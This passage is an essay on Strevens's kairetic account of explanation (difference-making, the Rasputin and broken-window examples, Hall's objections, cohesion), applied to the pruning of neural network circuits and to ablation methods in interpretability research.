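# Strevens's kairetic account of explanation and the pruning of neural network circuits

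## Strevens's account and neural network circuits

The kairetic account is a theory of scientific explanation. Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, developed it in papers from 2004 on and at length in his book *Depth* (2008). Its central claim is that a good explanation of an event describes only the causes that made a difference to whether it happened. To find those causes, one starts from a detailed, true description of how the event came about and removes, or makes less specific, whatever was not needed to bring the event about.

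Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use a method that looks similar to Strevens's. They pick one behaviour of a trained network and cut away parts of the network's computation until only the parts needed for that behaviour remain. They call what is left a circuit, and they often offer it as an explanation of the behaviour. Whether the circuit is an explanation in Strevens's sense depends on what they remove and how they describe what is left.

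### The relevance problem

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, a short essay on the book of the same name, reports a near-consensus among philosophers of science that to explain an event is to describe how it came about. But far too many things affect how any event comes about. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, imagines a sultan who dies of poisoned wine while a very heavy courtier stands nearby. The courtier's mass pulls on every molecule in the sultan's body, so had the courtier stood elsewhere, the molecules in the fatal reaction would have followed slightly different paths. The courtier is therefore physically connected to the death, as is everything else in the vicinity, but nobody would mention him in explaining it.

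The explanandum is the event or regularity to be explained. A causal influence is any physical effect of one event on another, including effects too slight to change the outcome. The courtier has a causal influence on the death, but only on its fine detail. If the explanandum were the death with the exact path of every molecule included, which Strevens calls the concrete event, nearly every influence would matter. Usually the explanandum is coarser and includes only the fact that the sultan died.

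One could accept that all the influences belong in the explanation. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, attributes a view like this to David Lewis. If Sam is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs that someone bought at midday, then on Lewis's view the explanation that includes the time of purchase is better, and we prefer the shorter one only because it is easier to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a related argument by Elliott Sober that extra low-level detail never spoils an explanation, which at worst "explains too much".

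Strevens disagrees. Learning that the courtier had some influence on the death tells us almost nothing about why the sultan died, because every large object in the room also had some influence. We want to know which influences decided whether he died. Strevens therefore splits the theory of explanation into two factors. The first is the full web of causal influences, which physics supplies. He does not much mind which philosophical theory of influence one adopts, provided that it fits what physics describes. The second is a test of relevance that selects the difference-makers from this web, the causal factors that belong in the explanation. A one-factor theory has no such test, so the courtier remains part of its explanation of the death.

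The division is a problem if fundamental physics contains no causal relations, as some philosophers hold, because the second factor would then have nothing to apply to.

### Causal models

The relevance test operates on a causal model, a set of statements from which the explanandum follows by a derivation that mirrors how it came about. Strevens's everyday example in *Mackie Remixed* is a prince who throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. (He speaks there of causally sufficient conditions; the causal model is the same idea worked out further.) The statements run roughly like this:

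1. At time t the prince threw the ball from a certain place at a certain velocity.
2. Nothing interfered with the ball's flight.
3. At time t + 1 the jar stood in a certain place.
4. By the laws of physics, a ball thrown like this will hit a jar in that place hard enough to break it, if nothing interferes.

Together, the four statements entail that the jar broke. The statement about the throw is essential, since the other three do not entail this on their own. The derivation is valid without any statement about the courtier's gravity.

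A causal model is veridical when all of its statements are true. This requirement settles some hard cases. Suppose that the prince's aim is off and that the sultan's mother also throws a ball, on target. The balls collide in mid-air. Hers flies wide, and his bounces onto the jar and smashes it. The prince's throw made a difference, even though her ball would have broken the jar if he hadn't thrown. A model in which her ball breaks the jar on its own needs the statement that nothing interfered with her ball, and that statement is false. Every veridical model in which the jar breaks therefore includes the prince's throw.

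Truth and logical entailment are still not enough. Suppose a courtier sneezed that morning. We can replace the first statement with two true ones, that the courtier sneezed and that either he did not sneeze or the prince threw the ball. Together they entail the throw, and so the breaking, and both are needed for the entailment. By logic alone, the sneeze therefore counts as essential to the breaking of the jar.

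Strevens responds by requiring causal entailment, in which every step of the derivation corresponds to a link in the actual causal process. The step from the throw to the impact meets this requirement, but the step from the sneeze and the either-or statement to the throw corresponds to nothing in the world. Weatherson's version of the requirement is that the derivation uses more or less only steps from "C" and "if C then E" to "E", and that in each step C actually caused E.

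Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, doubts that this definition correctly identifies difference-makers. His counterexample has five idealised neurons, of the kind philosophers draw in diagrams. C fires and makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A fires at the same moment as C and would have made E fire by way of B if C's firing had not blocked B. Intuitively, E fires because of C, and A is an unused backup. But A's firing also changes the colour in which E fires, so A has some causal influence on E. Four statements together entail that E fired: A fired, the neurons are wired this way, nothing outside interfered, and the usual laws for neurons hold. Given these, E fired through D if C fired, and through B if it did not. Without the statement that A fired, the conclusion no longer follows. A therefore looks like a difference-maker, and Hall finds nothing in Strevens's definition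 that clearly rules this derivation out.

In *Mackie Remixed* Strevens had already added a clause for a similar case, requiring that whatever the statements identify play a causal role in every situation that would make them true. The clause does not obviously help here, since A affects the colour of E's firing whichever route the signal takes. Hall would instead repair the account by appealing to the similarity between causal processes. His example should caution anyone who studies neural networks, where components can also substitute for one another.

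### Two directions of depth

Strevens's procedure starts with a veridical causal model, deletes the statements that the derivation doesn't need, and replaces others with less specific ones. If the original model gives the weight of a cannonball that broke a jar as exactly 2 kg, the procedure can replace this with "between 1 and 10 kg". The exact weight affected only how the jar broke, not whether it broke. The name "kairetic" reflects this distinction, since it comes from the Greek *kairos*, which Strevens glosses as a decisive point.

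Strevens connects his account to two senses in which people call an explanation deep. It may reach far down toward the ultimate physical causes of an event, or it may be very general, tracing the event to an abstract state of affairs that many different systems could share. A biologist, for example, may explain a population's present state by showing that it is a stable equilibrium, which the population would have reached from any starting point. Some philosophers have concluded that such an explanation cannot be causal, because it leaves out the actual starting point and the path taken. Strevens replies that a causal explanation should leave out the path, because it made no difference to where the population ended up.

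The two directions conflict, and Strevens's account limits the upward one by letting a model become more abstract only as long as it still causally entails the explanandum (or, for probabilistic explanations, makes it highly likely).

Strevens treats regularities the same way as single events. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one explains a regularity by taking the explanation of any one instance and dropping the initial conditions peculiar to that instance, which leaves the causal mechanism. This matters for circuits because researchers usually want to explain what a network does across a family of inputs.

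### What a network computes

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input.

Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Given the input "The capital of France is", the model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a more probable next token. Here "Paris" should get the highest score.

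Attention heads move information between positions. At position n, a head computes nonnegative weights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for that position and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the sum of aⱼVxⱼ over those positions, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and V is a matrix learned in training. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so carry information about the country to the position where the model uses it.

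Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work within a single position. Each one computes h = σ(w·x + b), where x is the vector at that position, w and b are trained weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies h by a vector of its own and adds the result to the running total.

One could write out all of these operations for a given input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this full record a "straightforward explanation" and classes it as valid, causal and falsifiable, but too complex to be good. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes further and says that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless as a genuine explanation of what the model does in specific contexts.

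The relevance problem arises here too, because many heads and neurons shift the score of "Paris" a little, as the courtier shifts the molecules. All of them count if the explanandum is the exact score, but most may not if it is only that "Paris" came first. Networks are easier to study than the sultan example in one respect. Strevens has to rely on physics for the web of causal influences, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation, change it and rerun the model. The first factor, causal influence, is therefore more or less given, and the open questions concern the second, explanatory relevance.

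### Circuits and ablation

The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such explanations. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines it, in the narrow technical sense, as research that discovers the causal mechanisms by which a network's intermediate representations turn input into output, in whole or in part. A circuit is a part of the computation, usually a set of attention heads and neurons with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Pruning removes everything outside the circuit.

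Researchers find out what a component contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and seeing what changes. The choice of value affects the result more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is not a neutral value. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour in question.

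Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the set, so the result depends on which set is used. If the set consists of many sentences of the form "The capital of … is", a head's average activation may still carry the information that the next word should be a capital. The test then shows only how the model produces Paris rather than Rome or Madrid.

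Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on a different input, such as "The capital of Italy is". The component actually produces this value, whereas it may never produce an average. But the new value also carries information from the other input and may push the model toward "Rome", so researchers often repeat the test with many different inputs.

It also matters how much one ablates at a time. Ablating one head while the rest of the network runs normally shows what would have happened without that head. Strevens rejects this kind of test for difference-making. If the sultan's mother stands ready to throw in case the prince fails, the jar breaks with or without the prince's throw, and yet his throw broke it. Strevens's procedure still counts his throw as a difference-maker, because a causal model that leaves her out can still entail the breaking. The nearer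 equivalent in a network is to ablate everything outside a proposed circuit at once and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole network.

Ablation is still a different operation from deletion. Strevens is explicit that removing gravity from the model of the jar leaves gravity free to have any strength, rather than setting it to zero. The network's output can be written as F(c, r), where c is the circuit and r is the activations everywhere else. We could delete r in Strevens's sense only if F(c, r) gave "Paris" for every possible r. Zero ablation checks r = 0, mean ablation checks one average, and resample ablation checks a sample of values that occur on other inputs.

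Probably no circuit would pass the strict version, since a large enough r would outweigh any circuit's effect. Gravity fails it too, because strong enough gravity would make the ball drop before it reached the jar. We can only loosen the statement about gravity to say that its strength is within some range. A careful description of a circuit would likewise have to include the condition that the rest of the network stays within some ordinary range.

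### Four tests for a pruned circuit

Strevens's requirements can be restated as four questions about any circuit. Neither Strevens nor the researchers who find circuits framed the requirements this way, and a circuit that fails one of these tests may still serve the purpose it was built for.

1. Is its description true of the network? This is veridicality. A subgraph can reproduce a behaviour while the accompanying account of what each head does is wrong.
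2. Is everything irrelevant gone? A circuit with a component that the behaviour could spare still has a courtier in the room.
3. Is what remains described no more specifically than needed? Pruning can decide that a head stays, but by itself it does not loosen anything that one says about the head. A list of surviving components with their exact weights resembles the jar model with the ball at exactly 2 kg.
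4. Do its realizations form one kind of process? Loosened descriptions fit many possible computations, and Strevens requires that these form one connected family, a condition he calls cohesion. He would have fundamental physics decide what counts as connected. For circuits that is awkward, because the same network can run on quite different chips, and the relevant likeness is presumably one between computations.

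## Rasputin's death and the removal of irrelevant causes

Grigori Rasputin was a Siberian mystic with great influence over the last Russian tsar's family. In 1916, conspirators decided to kill him. In the usual telling, they poisoned him and then shot him, but he survived both. They then tied him up and threw him into a freezing river, where he drowned. Parts of the story are probably legend, but Strevens needs it only as an example. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he draws on it throughout *Depth*.

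The courtier who stood near the dying sultan had only a minute effect on the death. The poison and the bullets are harder to dismiss because they affect how a man drowns. A wounded man with cyanide in his blood may struggle less than a healthy one, and his heart may stop sooner. Yet it seems wrong to say that Rasputin died because of the poison, so even a large influence can be irrelevant to explaining a death. Hall, who criticises other parts of the account, agrees with Strevens that the case shows that causal influence is too crude a guide to what explains what.

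### Deleting one statement at a time

Take the explanandum to be that Rasputin was dead by morning. The eliminative procedure starts with a causal model for this and tries deleting each statement in turn. A deletion stands if the remaining statements still causally entail the explanandum. The model might contain these statements (the list is an illustration, not Strevens's own):

1. During the evening Rasputin ate cyanide.
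2. Later the assassins shot him.
3. A heavy nobleman on the riverbank pulled on him slightly by gravity.
4. At midnight the assassins tied him up and dropped him into a freezing river.
5. He was alive at midnight.
6. Nobody rescued him before morning.
7. By the laws of physics and biology, a living person who goes into such a river tied up, and whom nobody rescues for hours, dies.

Statements 1, 2 and 3 can be removed because the other four entail the death. Statement 4 has to stay because the rest of the list could be true even if Rasputin had never gone near the water. Statement 6 has to stay because somebody might otherwise have pulled him out, and statement 7 has to stay because nothing else on the list connects the river to the death.

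The poison can't take the river's place in explaining the death. To derive the death from statement 1, we would have to add that nothing stopped the poison from working. But Rasputin survived it, so something did stop it. Perhaps the dose was too small, or he had eaten too much beforehand. The added statement would therefore be false, and a veridical model can't contain false statements. Strevens makes this argument about a sultan who survives a poisoning and the next day slips on a piece of broken jar and breaks his neck. Strevens assumes determinism, so a poison that fails to kill must have lacked some necessary condition. If pure chance decided whether the poison killed, the argument would not work as it stands.

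Statement 5 apparently has to stay, even though the remaining statements would still guarantee that Rasputin was dead by morning, because if he wasn't alive at midnight he was already dead. Without statement 5, the model would also fit a night on which the bullets killed him and the assassins threw his corpse into the river, so that the river had nothing to do with his death. Strevens requires that whatever a model identifies play a causal role in every situation that fits the model, which seems to rule out the shortened version. Elimination therefore depends on causal entailment even in this simple case.

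The result of deletion can depend on which cause is deleted first. Suppose that the ropes alone would have kept Rasputin from swimming to the bank, and that his wounds alone would have done so too. Whichever we delete first, the other becomes essential. Strevens discusses a similar case in which two palace guards throw scimitars at an intruder and hit his heart at the same moment. Each throw is essential to a model that leaves out the other. But once we also remove needless detail from the two models, they become the same model, in which a scimitar flew at the intruder and entered his heart, without specifying whose scimitar it was. Strevens thinks this matches our hesitation about whether either individual throw was the cause. In Rasputin's case, the shared description would be that something kept him from swimming, if ropes and wounds are similar enough to fall under one description.

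The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the procedure as a condition that everyday and scientific explanations must satisfy, not as a description of how people arrive at them. For example, people don't go through these steps to find out why someone died.

### Rival tests

The simplest alternative is a counterfactual test. In the form that *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* credits to Hume, one event caused another if both occurred and the second would not have occurred without the first. The test correctly rules out the poison, since Rasputin would have drowned without it. It does less well with the river, because the assassins had already tried twice to kill him and would presumably have shot him again if they had not thrown him in. He would have been dead by morning anyway, so by this test neither the river nor anything else on the list,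 apart from the laws, caused his death.

Strevens avoids this result the same way he does for the prince's throw, because a cause is relevant if it is essential to at least one true model. The river would be superfluous in a longer model that stated what the assassins would have done next, but it is essential to the shorter one. The counterfactual test in effect allows only one model, which describes the whole situation, including every backup.

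This permissive standard might let in too much, but it usually excludes backup causes, since a cause that never produced the effect must have lacked something it needed to do so. Strevens considers a version of the broken jar example in which the sultan's mother throws her ball just after the prince throws his. Both balls are on target, and his arrives first. Although nothing interferes with her ball, her throw doesn't belong to a true model in which the jar breaks. A derivation in which her ball hits the jar must state that the jar was standing there when the ball arrived, which is false because the prince had just smashed it.

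Another test counts a factor as relevant if it raises the probability of the outcome. Cyanide makes death much more likely, so this test wrongly counts the poison as a cause. Conditioning on whatever made the poison fail fixes this, because the poison then no longer raises the probability of death. But then we should presumably also condition on the assassins' determination, and given that, the river hardly raises the probability that Rasputin was dead by morning. In a deterministic world, conditioning on enough information turns every probability into 0 or 1, and the test gives the same wrong answer about the river as the counterfactual test.

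The philosopher James Woodward's manipulationist theory does better. Under this theory, we check whether changing one variable would change another while certain variables stay fixed. Let R be 1 if the assassins throw Rasputin into the river, let B be 1 if they make a further attempt, and let D be 1 if he is dead by morning. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose that B = 1 − R, because they try again only if they haven't drowned him, and that D is 1 whenever R or B is 1. On the actual night, R = 1 and B = 0. If we set only R to 0, B becomes 1 and Rasputin still dies. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and then set R to 0, D becomes 0 and he lives, so the river made a difference. The poison was not enough to kill him, so it doesn't appear in the equation for D, and changing it wouldn't change D.

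This agrees with Strevens on every item. But the manipulationist starts with variables such as R and B and with equations that already specify what depends on what. Strevens wants to derive those dependencies from the web of physical influences, using only truth and causal entailment. Hall objects that these are not enough.

### Hall's five neurons

The poison is easy to eliminate because any model in which it kills Rasputin must contain a false statement. Hall's diagram is a harder case. In it, C makes E fire through D, while A, the unused backup on the route through B, affects only E's colour. Hall's model includes A's firing but leaves open whether C fired, so it can entail that E fired without including the false statement that B was free to fire.

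The same problem arises in a modified version of the Rasputin story. Suppose the poison was slow but certain to kill him before morning, and he drowned in the river first. A model could then contain the poison, the absence of any antidote and the fact that only an earlier death would stop the poison from working. All of this is true, and it entails that he was dead by morning whether or not anyone threw him into the river. If we delete the poison, the model no longer entails his death, even though he died because he drowned.

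The obvious reply is that such a derivation proceeds by cases, according to whether C fired, and that no physical process corresponds to this reasoning. Hall answers that the conclusion can be derived without arguing by cases. He also asks what would entitle Strevens to say that the derivation fails to mirror how E came about. If we already had an account of causal processes that settled this, we would not need the test.

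Hall then checks the model against Strevens's official definition. It requires that each way of making the premises concrete, that is, each exact physical situation in which they hold, causally entails some exact way for the conclusion to be true. The check runs as follows:

1. Replace "A fired" with the exact physical state S₁ of the region that A occupies.
2. Call the state of the rest of the world at that moment Z.
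3. Physics then supplies a law that if A's region is in S₁ and everything else is in Z, E's region will be in state S₂ two units of time later, where S₂ is one particular way for E to fire.
4. From S₁, Z and this law, it follows that E's region was in S₂, and so that E fired.

On one of the theories of influence that Strevens allows, a derivation like this must apply a causal law, or a chain of them, and the law must hold because E's exact state depends on A's, given Z. E's exact state does depend on A's, because A's firing turns E green when it would otherwise have been red. Hall concludes that the model meets the definition as stated.

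The weak point seems to be that A affects E's colour, whereas the fact to be explained is that E fired. Strevens could require that the firing itself depend on A in the actual circumstances. But this is the counterfactual test again, and it would exclude C as well as A, because with A as a backup, E would have fired whatever C did. The manipulationist test avoids this problem. If we hold B silent and switch off C, E does not fire, and if we hold C's firing fixed and switch off A, E still fires. Anyone with a neural network's weights can run this kind of check, which is useful because some networks contain backups, such as the backup heads in GPT-2.

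Strevens (2012) responded in the same issue of the journal, in *Replies to Weatherson, Hall, and Lange*. His other work contains two possible answers. One is the clause about playing a causal role in every situation. Strevens introduced it for a case in which the sultan's mother resolves to break a jar herself if it is still intact in ten minutes, but the prince breaks it first. Her resolution guarantees that the jar will break but plays no part in how it actually breaks, so the clause excludes her resolution. The clause does not exclude A, because A affects E's colour. To exclude A, it would have to require a role in whether E fires, as distinct from what colour E is, and Strevens set out to explain that distinction.

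The more promising answer uses cohesion. Hall's model covers two kinds of process, one in which the signal reaches E through D and another in which it reaches E through B. To restrict the model to one route, we must add a statement about C. If we add that C did not fire, the model is false. If we add that C did fire, the model is true, but C, the wiring and the laws are now enough to entail that E fired, so elimination removes A. The model that contains C and leaves A open is cohesive, because in every situation that fits it the signal travels through D. The same reasoning removes the slow poison, provided that death by poison and death by drowning count as different kinds of process.

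A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* relies on cohesion even for a case in which two people throw at a bottle and one would have broken it if the other had not. Cohesion seems unnecessary there if a model in which the backup thrower breaks the bottle would have to include a false statement, such as that the bottle was still standing. It does seem necessary for models like Hall's, which leave open which cause produced the effect.

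Strevens already requires a finished explanation to be cohesive, so this defence is not ad hoc. But it means that a cause's relevance depends on the judgment that the routes through B and D are different kinds of process, rather than on causal entailment, which Strevens meant to settle it. Hall reaches much the same conclusion, and would develop the theory of similarity between processes first and derive relevance from it.

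One might instead give less weight to the verdict that C, and not A, explains why E fired. Clarke, in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, argues that no coherent theory can match the typical person's intuitions about both backup causes and cases in which something cancels a threat. He concludes that intuitions should not decide between theories of causation. But Strevens, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports, describes his aim as saying what kinds of explanations we give and why we give them, and he relies on our intuitions about Rasputin throughout. He therefore can't easily count the verdict on the poison as evidence and then disregard the verdict on A.

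### Why leave out a true cause?

Even if elimination removes the poison from the explanation, it is fair to ask why that is an improvement. Rasputin ate cyanide in the story, and it affected how he died, so the longer list of causes contains more truth than the shorter one.

Much of the debate goes back to Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg with one-inch sides that will not go through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the shapes explain this and that the position of every molecule does not. Sober, who thinks that extra detail at worst explains too much, replied that the molecules may interest other people even if they do not interest Putnam. Bradley quotes this reply in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* and takes a stronger position. He thinks that adding information always improves an explanation, even if it makes the explanation less useful to a particular listener.

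Bradley has to account for the many cases in which leaving out details seems to improve an explanation. He divides an explanation into a base, which states the particular facts, and a link, which is a conditional connecting those facts to the outcome. Suppose Bob's cough annoyed a conductor, and anyone's cough would have done the same. Leaving Bob out of the link adds information, because "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers more cases than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed". The best explanation therefore uses "someone" in the link but still names Bob in the base, where "Bob coughed" is more informative than "someone coughed". For Bradley, omitting a detail helps only where it makes a statement logically stronger.

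On this view, the best explanation of Rasputin's death has a general link, much like statement 7, and a base that contains everything true about the evening, including the cyanide and the nobleman on the riverbank. Bradley accepts consequences of this kind. He considers the objection that saying Socrates held the cup in his left hand adds nothing to an explanation of his death by hemlock. He replies that it does add something, and that it seems pointless only because we have limited time and speakers are not supposed to say more than the listener needs.

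To make this less odd, Bradley imagines someone who believes that a god called Dexter gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. Socrates was right-handed, so the believer can't understand why he died. Learning that Socrates drank with his left hand resolves the puzzle. Bradley infers that any fact can help explain any event, given suitable background beliefs, and that a base with more facts will therefore succeed for more people.

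The example does not count against Strevens. If Dexter existed, elimination would keep the fact about the left hand as a difference-maker, because without it Socrates might have received the antidote and his death would no longer follow. If Dexter doesn't exist, the fact removes an obstacle that exists only in the believer's mistaken picture of events. As the Notre Dame review notes, Strevens is concerned with explanation in the sense of a set of facts in the world, and a mistaken belief doesn't add to that set.

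Bradley's more direct challenge is that if explanations should mention only what made a difference, we need to know which alternatives to compare with what actually happened. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. "Because the card was scarlet rather than maroon" is a bad explanation, since the pigeon pecks at maroon as well. "Because the card was scarlet rather than turquoise" is a good one, though it still names the exact shade. So the fault lay in the choice of contrast, not in the detail. But to choose turquoise over maroon, one already has to know that the pigeon responds to red, and the less detailed explanation includes this fact explicitly. Strevens also doesn't have to choose a contrast, because he deletes a statement without assuming anything in its place and checks whether the outcome still follows from the rest.

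Strevens's best answer to the general question starts from his remark that learning of a mere influence tells us almost nothing. When we put a fact into an explanation, we assert both the fact and that the outcome happened partly because of it. In the story, it is true that Rasputin ate cyanide but false that he died because he ate it. Adding the poison to the explanation therefore adds a falsehood about what mattered, and Bradley himself holds that truth is a virtue of belief.

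The problem with the longer explanation is in what it means, though Bradley could say that it is merely misleading. A speaker can withdraw a misleading suggestion without contradicting himself. For example, someone who knows that Bill is at the pub might say that he is in the library or the pub, then add that he is in fact at the pub. But nobody can coherently say that Rasputin died because he ate cyanide but that the cyanide had nothing to do with his death.

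He could also say that the base only lists conditions and the link shows which of them mattered. That is fair, but it makes the base a description of the evening and the explanation the part that the link picks out. The disagreement would then be mostly about which of the two to call an explanation.

This answer works better for the poison than for Putnam's molecules. The poison was a separate cause that did nothing toward the outcome, whereas the molecules make up the square peg that got stuck. Giving their positions describes the peg in needless detail, but it is much less clear that doing so asserts anything false. Sober may therefore be right about excess detail in describing a real cause even if he is wrong about idle causes. Likewise, it is false to include an attention head in a circuit if the behaviour does not depend on that head, but giving the exact weights of the heads that do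 matter may only make the description longer than it needs to be.

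## A broken window and the limits of abstraction

Deletion removes causes that made no difference, such as Rasputin's poison, but it can't remove needless detail from the description of a real cause, because it keeps or drops each statement whole. Strevens therefore adds weakening, the step that turned the cannonball's exact weight into a range.

### From exact values to a threshold

In an invented example, someone throws a red rock with a mass of 0.5 kg at a window, and it hits the glass at 8 m/s. Suppose, to keep the physics simple, that this window breaks whenever a rock hits it with a momentum (mass times speed) of at least 2 kg m/s. This rock's momentum is 0.5 × 8 = 4 kg m/s, so the window breaks. A causal model might contain these statements:

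1. The rock was red.
2. Its mass was 0.5 kg.
3. It hit the window at 8 m/s.
4. Any rock that hits this window with a momentum of at least 2 kg m/s breaks it.

We can delete statement 1, but we have to keep statements 2 and 3. Without statement 2, the model would also fit a 0.1 kg pebble, whose momentum at 8 m/s is only 0.8. Without statement 3, it would also fit a 0.5 kg rock that arrives at 3 m/s, whose momentum is only 1.5. Deletion therefore stops with the exact mass and speed still in the model, although a 0.4 kg rock at 7 m/s would have broken the window too.

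If we weaken one statement at a time, the result depends on which we weaken first. At 8 m/s, any mass of 0.25 kg or more is enough to break the window, so we could weaken statement 2 to "at least 0.25 kg". We could then weaken the speed to "at least 8 m/s" but no further, because a 0.25 kg rock needs that speed. If we start with the speed instead, we end up with at least 4 m/s and at least 0.5 kg. Both results leave out a 2 kg rock at 1 m/s, which would also break the window.

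The solution is to weaken the two statements together. Where m is the mass and v the speed, m = 0.5 and v = 8 together entail that mv ≥ 2. With statement 4, mv ≥ 2 entails that the window broke. This condition covers everything that either of the other results covers, and the 2 kg rock as well. We can't weaken the condition further to mv ≥ 1, because some rocks that meet it would bounce off.

Strevens's definition of an abstraction allows this joint step. According to the Notre Dame review, an abstraction of a model may refer only to causal influences mentioned in the original, and its statements must follow from those in the original.

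A causal model is more general when it would be true of a wider range of possible systems. The original model is true only of red rocks with one mass and one speed. Deleting the colour adds rocks of other colours, and weakening the exact mass and speed to a threshold adds every combination above it. Each range contains the one before it, so we can rank these models by generality without measuring their ranges. We would need a measure to compare "at least 0.25 kg and 8 m/s" with "at least 0.5 kg and 4 m/s", because their ranges overlap but neither contains the other.

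Other philosophers discuss the same idea as proportionality, the principle that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Ezra Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* (2024) surveys their theories. One of its examples, from Woodward, is a platform that collapses under any weight above 1000 kg. If someone puts 1600 kg on it, "a weight of more than 1000 kg" describes the cause better than "a weight of 1600 kg". A description can also be too general. If a bridge would have survived the slow failure of a bolt, "the bolt snapped" leaves out that it snapped suddenly. In Strevens's version, a cause must be sufficient for its effect, and no more general cause may also be sufficient.

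Rubenstein lists Strevens among the few who think a causal claim must be proportional to be true. Strevens treats "c caused e" as shorthand for the claim that c is part of a causal explanation of e. On this view, it would be strictly false that the rock's hitting the window at 8 m/s caused it to break, which is hard to believe. The claim may instead be true but misleading. Even then, citing the threshold does more than avoid misleading people, because we can learn from it, but not from the exact speed, which slower or lighter rocks would also have broken the window.

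### A rock or a sonic boom

Weakening needs a limit, because any true statement entails the same statement with an alternative added. For example, "a rock hit the window with a momentum of at least 2" entails "either a rock hit the window with a momentum of at least 2, or a sonic boom strong enough to break the window reached it". The longer statement still entails that the window broke, and it fits more possible systems. It is clearly a worse explanation, because it doesn't tell us whether a rock or an aircraft was responsible, yet it would count as better if we judged by generality alone.

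We could keep adding hailstones, hammers and bombs until the model included only the fact that something happened that was enough to break the window. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an either-or statement). It is especially serious for Strevens because he removes whatever is more specific than the outcome requires. By that standard, even the fact that a rock hit the window is excess detail. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives Laura Franklin-Hall's example of the pigeon trained to peck at red. We would have to say that the pigeon pecked because it saw a red target, received food, had its chin tickled, or had its cerebellum electrically stimulated.

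We could cover both the original case and the boom by saying only that the pressure on the glass was more than it could bear. This description mentions neither cause, so it can fit Strevens's definition of an abstraction even though the original model didn't mention a boom. It may be a fair description of the last instant, but it leaves out where the pressure came from.

Banning the word "or" does not help either, as Rubenstein (2024) points out in *Cohesive proportionality*. If "gred" means "red or green", we can describe a disjunctive property in one word, while "red or orange" contains "or" but seems to pick out a single stretch of the colour spectrum.

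A claim can be too general without being disjunctive. Suppose Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle and destroys it. "Some object hit it with suitable momentum" is more general than "Lucy dropped that rock on it", but the claim about Lucy seems at least as good. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* warns that demanding the most general cause could exclude every particular individual from the causes of anything, and so separate causation from moral responsibility. The threshold model of the window has this problem too, because it doesn't mention who threw the rock. Starting the model earlier, with the throw, doesn't help, because "someone threw it" would be enough without naming the thrower.

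### Cohesion

Strevens excludes the sonic boom by requiring cohesion. A realizer of a model is an exact physical situation in which the model's statements are true. Strevens proposes that a model is cohesive if its realizers form "a contiguous set in causal similarity space". Each point in this space is one exact way the causal process could go, and physically similar processes lie close together. A contiguous set is roughly a single region with no gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens holds that rock impacts and sonic booms don't together form such a region, and he relies on fundamental physics to determine which processes lie close together.

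Mapping this space would be hard, so Strevens offers a test called dynamic contiguity. We represent the complete state of a physical system at one moment as a point in a state space, which has a dimension for every number needed to specify the state. As the system changes, the point moves and traces a line, which Strevens calls a thread. We draw the thread of every realizer and check whether the threads form a contiguous set. A cohesive model must pass this test, but passing it doesn't guarantee cohesion.

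The momentum model passes. To get from the actual rock to a 2 kg rock at 1 m/s, we can gradually increase the mass to 2 kg while keeping the speed at 8 m/s, then reduce the speed to 1 m/s. The first change raises the momentum from 4 to 16, and the second lowers it to 2. The window breaks at every stage, so there is no gap.

But the either-or model seems to pass as well. Let p be the rock's momentum and b the strength of the boom, and suppose that the window breaks if p ≥ 2 or b ≥ 1. On a graph of p against b, these points form an L-shaped region with no gap. We can start with a rock and no boom, increase the boom to 1 while the rock still hits the window, and then take away the rock, and the window breaks at every stage. Strevens could set aside the situations in which a rock and a boom both break the window, or treat them as a different kind of process. Either response relies on a judgment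 about kinds of process that can't be drawn from the threads.

Hall gives an example that raises a similar difficulty. One projectile hits a window and breaks it. Another, launched only slightly differently, breaks the sound barrier, and its sonic boom breaks the window. Hall considers these substantially different ways of breaking a window, and concludes that cohesion must apply to whole causal processes, not just to their starting conditions.

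Threads represent whole processes, but if small changes in the starting state cause only small changes later, a gapless range of launches produces a gapless set of threads. Suppose a projectile is already travelling faster than sound, and we gradually shift its aim from the pane to a point just beside it. If the glass breaks every time, the whole range passes the test. That may be one reason not to treat dynamic contiguity as sufficient for cohesion. If it isn't sufficient, cohesion depends on the causal similarity space, which the test was supposed to let us avoid.

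### The explanatory kernel

Strevens chooses between models by their combined generality, cohesion and accuracy, where accuracy is how closely what a model entails matches the explanandum. An explanatory kernel is the abstraction of a veridical causal model that does best on all three together. The Notre Dame review explains that a kernel is a complete explanation of an event, and that a statement helps to explain the event only if it belongs to one of the event's kernels.

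For the broken window, the candidates compare as follows:

| What the model says hit the window | Entails that the window broke | Cohesive |
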